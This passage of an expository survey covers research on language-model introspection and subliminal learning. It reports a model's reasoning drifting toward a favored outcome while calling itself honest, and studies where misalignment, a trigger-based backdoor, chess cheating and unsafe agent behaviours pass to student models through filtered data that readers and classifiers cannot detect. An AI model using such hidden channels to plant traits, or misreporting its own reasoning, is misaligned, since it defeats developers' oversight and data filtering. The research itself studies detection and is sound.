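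Researchers can estimate how many answers a bias affected without knowing which ones. If a biased answer always comes out the favored way, and an unbiased one comes out that way as often as it did before, then:

share biased = (favored share now − favored share before) / (1 − favored share before)

Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so half of its estimates should have fallen on each side if the bet had no influence. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates fell on the good side, which implies that the bet influenced about 80% of them.

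In this case, though, a single chain of thought could contain signs of the bias. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate stayed below 40 million. The estimate in the summary of Claude's reasoning fell from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million, and the summary repeatedly described it as honest. All of these numbers were in Claude's context when it answered.

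## Do models know things about themselves that they fail to report?

Claude could have noticed that its giraffe estimates favored the good cause, but so could anyone who read the summary of its reasoning. If Claude had reported the bias, the report therefore wouldn't have been evidence of privileged access. Psychologists had a way to test for such access in people long before language models existed.

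### The subject and the stranger

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

A false explanation like this can't settle whether people have privileged access, because some of the passersby may have suspected the truth and not wanted to look foolish. Nor would a true explanation settle it. A driver who says "I stopped because the light turned red" is right, but any bystander would have given the same reason.

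Nisbett and Wilson compared people's accounts of what influenced their judgments with strangers' guesses. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts across the files, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee during her interview, so they could calculate each fact's real influence on the ratings. After rating her, the women said how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone's ratings.

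| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the strangers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about what influences people, and proposed counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

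*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test of access, because a subject with real insight and an observer with a good theory would also agree. Subjects doing better than observers would be good evidence of access, but a tie is only a lack of such evidence. On intelligence, the observers were so accurate that subjects could hardly have done better, so that tie is not very informative. The ties on the other three ratings are more informative, although each correlation rests on only five facts and on group averages, which could hide a few subjects with real insight.

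### A model against another model

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. The researchers gave a model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked it to predict the second character of its response without writing any reasoning. They then checked the prediction by giving the model the same prompt in a separate conversation. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behavior. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same examples.

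On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did (49.4% versus 36.6%). More examples didn't seem to help GPT-4o predict Llama, since its accuracy leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about hypothetical behavior. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often.

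One proposed explanation is that the models predict their own outputs by simulating themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the response was long, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write.

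A model could use self-simulation to predict its answer without learning why it would give it. Self-simulation also seems to help little with hidden influences. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did (76.5%).

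### When the outsider does as well

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each may be bad at predicting the other only because they behave differently. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, including copies of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. None of the models was trained to predict itself.

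They used pairs of sentences that differ in one small feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not. A model's own preference is the difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

Δ Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If models can introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

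Asking a model which sentence is grammatical and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the sentences both usually identified the grammatical one, but the two methods agreed only weakly (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than this similarity would predict. So the probabilities contain information about a model's grammar that its answers to questions about grammar leave out. However, a small advantage in predicting its own probabilities would be hard to detect when the models it is compared with are so similar to it.

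Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models about their *temperature*, a setting that controls how often they pick unlikely tokens. The models' reports were no more accurate than chance or other models' guesses. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same inference.

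Reporting its own sampling temperature is a difficult test for a model, because the temperature takes effect only after the network has calculated its probabilities. The model would have to notice that its text contained many tokens to which it had assigned low probability. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can report facts that its activations represent directly.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Both kinds of probe did equally well on ordinary questions, where models mostly get the same ones right. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations were better predictors for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. This is evidence that the model contains private information,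 but the study tested only probes, so it doesn't establish that the model could report that information.

A model's past behavior can be more useful than its self-reports for predicting what it will do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own measured behavior and predicted how they would behave on other tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' behavior with a correlation of 0.28.

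*Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines experiments in which researchers sorted sentences into groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. Classifiers that received only the input, before the network had processed it, did about as well as the model. The model could therefore have succeeded without monitoring its own activations, which the task had seemed to require.

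In one version, the label reflected how strongly a model's activations favored its stored knowledge (for example, that Paris is the capital of France) when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted its label correctly 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the names of the country and the false capital was right 57% of the time.

The near-chance results mentioned earlier came from scrambling the labels before deriving a direction from the activations, so that the models could no longer infer the labels from the meaning of the sentences. Those results are harder to interpret because the models had to learn an arbitrary pattern from a limited number of examples, and they might have failed even with some access to their activations.

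### Injecting a concept

Researchers can keep the answer out of the prompt by creating a fact that exists only in the model's activations. In *concept injection*, they record a model's activations on, for example, a text in capital letters and subtract its activations on a comparison text. They then add the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought. The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so someone who sees only the prompt can't guess better than chance whether a thought was injected.

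In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named a concept injected into their activations about 20% of the time, at the best layer and injection strength. Most of the models tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could produce that result. When the injected concept was text in all capitals, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

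The study requires a report to meet four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. This dependence must run through the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not simply turn the state into words. For example, a model with an injected "love" vector might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" just because the vector makes that word likely. Asking whether the model notices anything unusual is a better test, since the vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes". But the evidence for the last condition is still indirect.

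Concept injection can also change what a model reports about its intentions. When the researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, Claude later called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude apparently consulted its earlier activations to decide what it had meant, so the researchers could mislead it by altering them.

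### A signal that fades before the output

In most of these trials, the injection was still active when the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed the injection before questioning the model. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. The visible conversation was always the same, so any effect on the answer had to come from these stored results.

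As described earlier, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included an explanatory document, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% when it didn't. Detecting the smaller difference reliably from sampled answers alone would take roughly 39,000 answers with the injection and as many without it. If half of all trials contain an injection, one sampled answer carries about 0.21 bits of information about whether its trial had one when the document is included, and less than 0.0001 bits when it isn't.

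The activations contained a much clearer signal. The *logit lens* applies the model's last step, which converts activations into next-token probabilities, to an earlier layer. With this method, the difference between injected and ordinary runs appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

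The difference between the two kinds of run shows that the activations contained information about the injection that mostly didn't reach the answer. This is better evidence than the lens's probability for "yes", which the model never uses because later layers still have to process those activations. The lens result doesn't establish that the model decided on "yes" and then suppressed it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the signal may fade because of a mechanism Macar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B. In that model, some features respond to an injection and inhibit later features that produce a default "no". Removing directions associated with refusal from the activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that training teaches the model to deny such things by default. It is unknown whether the same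 mechanism operates in Qwen.

The activations also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the lens to read its choice of number at layer 62. A perfect choice would provide 3.17 bits. The highest result was 1.66 bits, from a prompt that included a poetic question about whether anything was "echoing" and a text on the history of human introspection. When the researchers asked directly about an injected thought, adding the explanatory document raised the information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

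Identification accuracy varied widely by concept and prompt. With the poetic prompt, the model correctly identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread. With the direct question and the explanatory document, it identified death only 6% of the time. Across all injections in that condition, the model, a version of Qwen specialized for writing code, chose programming 43% of the time. The prompts that yielded the most information about the concept left yes-or-no detection at chance, so a model can do better than chance at identifying an injected concept without being able to report whether an injection occurred.

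Across 24 combinations of question and document, detection accuracy in the main Qwen model varied widely. With the direct question, it was as low as 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, because one document made the model less likely to answer "yes" after an injection. The best combination, which reached 84%, paired a question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" with a page of meaningless Latin filler. That question may be easier because the injected concept could seem salient to the model without the model detecting the interference.

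The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. When given the document, Llama answered "yes" in 97% of the trials without an injection. Its accuracy implies that it answered "yes" in only about 73% of the trials with an injection. Its answers still depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction. An observer who knew this could learn something from the answers, though they would mislead a user who took them at face value.

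### Does injection simply favor "yes"?

Injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. After correction for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections equally increased its tendency to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also treats yes-or-no detection as confounded in small models.

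The same small model did much better on questions where a general preference for "yes" wouldn't help. It was up to 88% accurate at identifying which of ten sentences had received the injection, and up to 83% accurate at identifying which of two had received the stronger injection. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran several controls, some of which answer the objection better than others. In one, injection changed the answers to factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large change in odds can be a tiny change in probability when the probability starts near zero. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to a factual question started at 1 in 100,000, the same multiplication would raise it to only about 0.08%, which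 is too small a change for this control to rule out.

Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control. Multiplying the odds by 82 would raise a probability of 50% to about 99%, but the answers to these questions moved by at most 8 points. A uniform shift therefore can't explain the main result, provided that each question started near 50%, not just their average. On questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection moved the answers by up to 25.8 points, so it probably favors "yes" somewhat when the model is unsure.

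In another control, the researchers replaced the concept with random noise of the same size. The noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that changes of the same size can do different amounts of damage. Random noise may disrupt the model's processing less than a meaningful concept does.

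The identification test is the hardest to explain away, since a preference for "yes" can't explain how a model picks the right number from a shuffled list. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept, that reading a concept from the inner layers shows only that the injection still has an effect there, not that the model recognizes it as an injection.

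*Can LLMs Introspect?* tested recognition by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injection here too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate option, the models couldn't reliably tell text manipulation from injection. They may be detecting that something is odd without identifying its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change can itself count as introspective access, if the report depends on the change and doesn't just translate it into an answer.

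That dispute is about what to call the ability. Even if the model detects only an oddity, its activations differ clearly between injected and ordinary runs, but its default answer barely changes.

### Reports that change when the task does not

Self-reports can also change when the fact they describe stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, the model rated its own distress from 1 (at ease) to 7.

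The models could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to neutral. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their distress ratings by an average of 1.17 points, ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect, and none on Claude's ratings. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the returned message neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

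Part of the drop may come from timing. The soothing tool's description instructed models to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain", so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool had no such instruction, so comparing the two doesn't rule this out. But timing alone wouldn't explain why ratings stayed lower over whole sessions when the soothing tool was available.

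Szeider calls this a failure of *semantic invariance*, the requirement that a report on the state of the task stay the same if only irrelevant wording changes. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how the task is going, but they could still accurately report an internal state that the description had changed. To find out, a researcher would have to measure the activations as well as the ratings.

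### How much a denial tells an observer

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has injected a concept into the Qwen model, and asks the model about it without providing the explanatory document. If the model answers "no", the observer should lower the estimate only to 49.97%, because the model almost always says "no" whether or not a concept was injected. With the document, a "no" lowers the estimate to about 38%. A denial is therefore informative only to the extent that the model would have answered differently if what it denied were true.

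The model's inner layers carried a clear signal even when its answers were denials, so a model's failure to report something is weak evidence that it can't. Before concluding that it can't, a researcher should at least vary the question, look at the probabilities behind the answer, and check the activations for a signal.

Even when a model's activations carry a signal, there may be no question that gets the model to report it. In Ferrara's experiments, the models didn't name the pain state without extra training, however they were asked. That is much better evidence that they couldn't report it than a single denial would be, at least for those models and those ways of asking.

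## Can a model's text carry traits that no reader can see in it?

In the concept-injection experiments, the clearest signal was in the model's activations, which a transcript doesn't show. But text can also contain information about its author that readers can't see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote. They call it *subliminal learning* when a trait passes from one model to another through training text that doesn't visibly mention the trait.

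### Owls in the numbers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give one copy of a model, the *teacher*, a trait. Usually they do this with a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discards every response that isn't purely numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists. They leave out the system prompt, then ask the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

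The students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026. For students of a teacher with no favorite, the figure was 12%. Those students had also trained on numbers, so number training alone doesn't explain the difference.

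Cloud and colleagues also used a *misaligned* teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still became misaligned. In other experiments, students acquired traits from code and from chains of thought about mathematics problems, even when the filter kept only correct answers and harmless reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed any reference to the trait. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and showed a model examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. In another test, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, which has a different base model. That would be strange if the numbers had a meaning that any capable reader could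 learn. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore says that the teacher and student need the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

As with the essay grader's length bias, a signal can be invisible in one output but clear across many. Suppose that loving owls raises a teacher's chance of writing one particular number from 1% to 1.1%. Then 10,000 lists of ten numbers would contain it about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and chance typically shifts the count by only about 30. A statistician who knew the teacher's usual habits could detect the excess but would not know that it was related to owls. A student with the right starting weights could get usable information about the teacher's preference from the lists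 that the statistician mostly could not.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about a teacher and a student model that start with identical weights. Training changes the teacher's weights slightly. The student then takes one sufficiently small step of *gradient descent*, which adjusts its weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the mismatch between its outputs and the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. This step moves the student toward the teacher or, as Madl (2026) adds in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, at right angles to the teacher's change, but never away from the teacher.

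The reasoning is short if the error is the squared difference between outputs. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its component in the teacher's direction has the same sign as

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

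A square can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs being compared. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about. If Δ was a small step toward a preference for owls, any movement along Δ also strengthens the student's preference for owls.

A model with a single weight w shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its score for liking owls is 2w and its score for writing the digit 7 is 3w. Training the teacher to like owls more raises w from 1 to 1.1, which also raises the digit score from 3 to 3.3. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns to match that digit score must also raise w to 1.1, so its owl score rises from 2 to 2.2. In a different model, the owl score might still be 2w but the digit score 6 − 3w. The digit score also starts at 3, but this student has to lower w to 0.9 to reach 3.3, so its owl score falls to 1.8.

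The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It applies to teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where a system prompt gave the teacher its trait without changing its weights.

It also fits a demonstration with image classifiers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this demonstration from 100 random starting points. Each network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on images of digits, it recognized 55% of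 them on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora also examined the student's updates after the first step. The updates pointed slightly toward better digit recognition in 78% of steps, but their average cosine with the direction that improves recognition was only 0.0075, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is perfect agreement. When they removed the component in that direction from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. A very small but persistent bias in the updates therefore caused the transfer in this network.

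### What passes from teacher to student

Researchers disagree about the mechanism in language models. Zur and colleagues proposed that it lies in the last layer, which scores far more tokens than it has dimensions, so raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of unrelated *entangled* tokens, such as "087". A teacher model that favors owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl". Prompting a model with "087" can make it favor owls, which supports this proposal.

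However, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens from the training data. Measures of entanglement also predict poorly which traits will transfer. In twelve settings that Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, the correlations between these measures and transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44.

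Entanglement seems to matter more when the student can learn from related words. Madl trained students on a teacher that favored a company name, but removed the name from the training signal. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average. Editing the last layer to separate the name from its neighbors nearly eliminated the effect, while random edits of the same size did not. Those neighbors were often words with related meanings, which lists of numbers don't contain.

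Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different favorites would write different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the student's training mostly removes the transfer. This result is good evidence about where in the text the signal is, but it doesn't explain how training on a few digits makes the student favor owls.

Blank and colleagues try to explain that step with steering vectors. They measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to a model's activations. When they kept the prompt but removed this direction from the teacher's activations, a student trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the direction, the student picked up the preference. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training,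 and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new preference.

This account also helps predict which traits students will acquire. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference that steering could produce in the original model had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the preference that students acquired. Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect didn't transfer at all. The account may also explain why the base model matters, because different models represent the same concept along different directions.

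In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the student learned to imitate the steering vector when they steered the teacher, but showed no such pattern when they prompted the teacher instead. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students' shifts with a vector from the request "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the teacher's own system prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a steering vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

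Another experiment tested whether the numbers reflect meaningful associations. For example, a cat lover might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such associations, but it should strengthen the transfer if the transfer comes from accidental connections in the network. With the same noise added to teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This supports the explanation based on accidental connections, although it doesn't rule out some contribution from meaning.

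On their account, a prompt about tigers and one about lions need not produce similar numbers. But Zhao and Zhong found that teachers with related favorites tend to change number probabilities in similar ways, and that this similarity correlates with transfer (0.28 to 0.72). Both results make sense if the link between concepts and numbers is arbitrary but smooth, so that concepts with similar activations have similar effects on the numbers.

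### A result that depends on the training recipe

In *low-rank fine-tuning*, or LoRA, developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. The *rank* limits how complex the change can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappears when developers train all the weights.

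The strength of the trait also depends on the prompt. In one of the Qwen students, 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves when the system prompt was the same as in training, but only 12.9% did without a system prompt. For cats and eagles, switching on the added weights only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt restored most of the effect. The preference had apparently become tied to a word present throughout training.

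Calling subliminal learning an "artifact" seems too strong, however. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave teachers a trained steering vector instead of a prompt, and the trait passed to the student even when all the student's weights could change. It also passed on with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient in language models. The image classifiers don't use LoRA. So low rank may be necessary for a weak signal from a prompted teacher, but it isn't necessary for subliminal learning in general.

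Results for the same model can also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe reported that Llama 3.1 8B named the target animal almost 100% of the time after training on a prompted teacher's numbers. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and searched for good training settings, so not finding the effect in one setup is weak evidence that it can't occur in that model.

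Results can vary widely even within one setup. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on records of an AI agent's actions after filtering out destructive ones. With one more record removed out of 1,200, a student's rate of destructive behavior rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. A single record is unlikely to have made so large a difference, so the increase is probably chance variation between training runs.

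Shuffling a teacher's numbers, or having them paraphrased, destroys the signal. But paraphrasing can transmit a trait when the biased teacher does it, because the teacher adds its own signal to someone else's text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found that such paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the original text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

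### Related traits, pictures and skills

The student doesn't always acquire the same trait the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability. The teacher's own favorite gained the most in 24.7% of cases, far above the 3.3% expected by chance. The gains tended to go to related answers. When one teacher's favorite was vermilion, its student's probability of answering "red" rose by a factor of about 50,000 relative to a control student, while its probability of answering "vermilion" rose by less than 20%.

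A student model can also pick up the subject of its teacher's opinion but little of the opinion itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked what animal they love, the students named cats 42% of the time if the teacher loved them and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's opinion made a much larger difference for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

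The same researchers used these students to interpret text prompts for an image generator. With a student of a cat-loving teacher, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colors and art styles hardly changed. The student had trained only on numbers, not images.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex traits can be passed on. One teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. Another learned a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French when a prompt contained a female name.

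| Trait | Student's training material | Student | Comparison | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (variance explained) | Probabilities behind word lists and ordinary answers | 38% | 27% for a linear formula | 92% |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | Text of ordinary answers | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model | 95.2% |
| French after a female name | Probabilities behind number lists | 23.5% | 0% after a male name | 95.5% |
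| Cheating at chess | Probabilities behind number lists | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model | Nearly 100% |

In three of the four experiments, as the second column shows, the students learned from the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, which a reader of the finished text never sees. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the actual words instead, it learned to answer the random-network questions in the right format but explained none of the variance. The backdoor passed through the numbers alone, but that took 50 times as much data and produced French in at most 17% of cases. Letter counting is the best evidence that ordinary text can pass on a skill, though the original model already had some of that skill.

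Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task. It did as well as the student on familiar inputs, but explained only 11% of the variance on inputs between the whole numbers used in training, compared with the student's 29%. So a single vector at one layer doesn't seem to capture everything the student learned.

It is uncertain whether traits transfer between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, although Nemotron could learn the task directly. Draganov and colleagues did find transfer between models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). Broad answers may contain faint hints in their meaning that other models can use, which would be a different mechanism from the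 one in the number lists. Within a single family, models can still express a trait after ten generations of training on the previous model's outputs, as all three chains did in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

### Could the teacher have said so?

Number lists from a teacher model prompted to love owls contain information about the teacher that readers can't see. But the teacher could easily have reported the trait, which is stated in its system prompt and which it will report if asked. An observer who has that report learns little or nothing more from the numbers about the teacher's favorite animal. The numbers are informative only because the filter removed every other sign of it.

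But the teacher, like the essay grader with its length bias, might not be able to report how the trait affects its numbers. For example, it could report its preference for owls but not that it writes 087 too often.

The random network is more interesting because its 420 parameters are hard to summarize in a sentence. Dubiński and colleagues tried to give an untrained model the skill through system prompts, including a description of the network's structure and up to 128 worked examples. With every prompt, the model did worse than if it had always given the average answer. But the researchers wrote the prompts, so the experiment doesn't test what the teacher could report, and 128 examples are far fewer than the 50,000 the teacher needed.

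A better test would start with a trait that the teacher fails to report when asked, such as the pain state that Ferrara's steered models never named. If a student acquired that state from the teacher's numbers, the numbers would contain information that was missing from the teacher's self-reports as well as invisible to readers of the filtered text.

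## Can the hidden content of a text be recovered in words?

A student model can learn its teacher's love of owls from lists of numbers, but it learns this as a change in its weights, not as a readable statement. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts try to put the preference into words. They start from a proof that, in principle, the numbers identify the system prompt that gave the teacher its preference.

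### The prompt that fits best

Suppose an investigator has the teacher's number lists and a copy of the original model, but not the teacher's prompt. The investigator can give the model any candidate prompt s and calculate how surprising the lists are under it. Let x be a request to continue some numbers, s* the teacher's real prompt, and y a response that the teacher sampled under s*. The average surprise, or loss, is

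L(s) = average over x and y of −log p(y | x, s)

Hu and colleagues rewrite this loss as a sum:

L(s) = average over x of H(p(· | x, s*)) + average over x of KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

H is the entropy of the teacher's responses, the surprise that remains even for someone who knows the real prompt, because the teacher picks its numbers partly at random. H is the same for every candidate prompt. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra surprise from using s instead of s*. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two prompts lead to the same probabilities. So no prompt can fit better, on average, than the one the teacher had.

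Another prompt could still tie with it. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues extend a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, for almost any random starting weights, different inputs give a model different internal states, even after training. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them.

The extra surprise can be tiny for each number and still add up. In the earlier example, loving owls raised a teacher's chance of writing one particular number from 1% to 1.1%. Each number then provides only about 0.00007 bits of evidence for the owl prompt over a neutral one, but 10,000 lists of ten numbers provide about 7 bits, or odds of roughly 130 to 1. Telling "You love owls" from "You adore owls" would probably take far more data, since the two prompts should lead to nearly the same numbers. A real dataset is therefore more likely to reveal the prompt's meaning than its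 exact wording.

Real data also break the theorem's assumptions. The theorem describes an average over unlimited responses sampled from the teacher's full probabilities, but Hu and colleagues had 10,000 responses per dataset. Their Qwen model's default settings ruled out unlikely tokens and penalized repetition, and a filter then removed responses in the wrong format. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the best prompt when there are far too many candidates to try.

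### From numbers to a sentence

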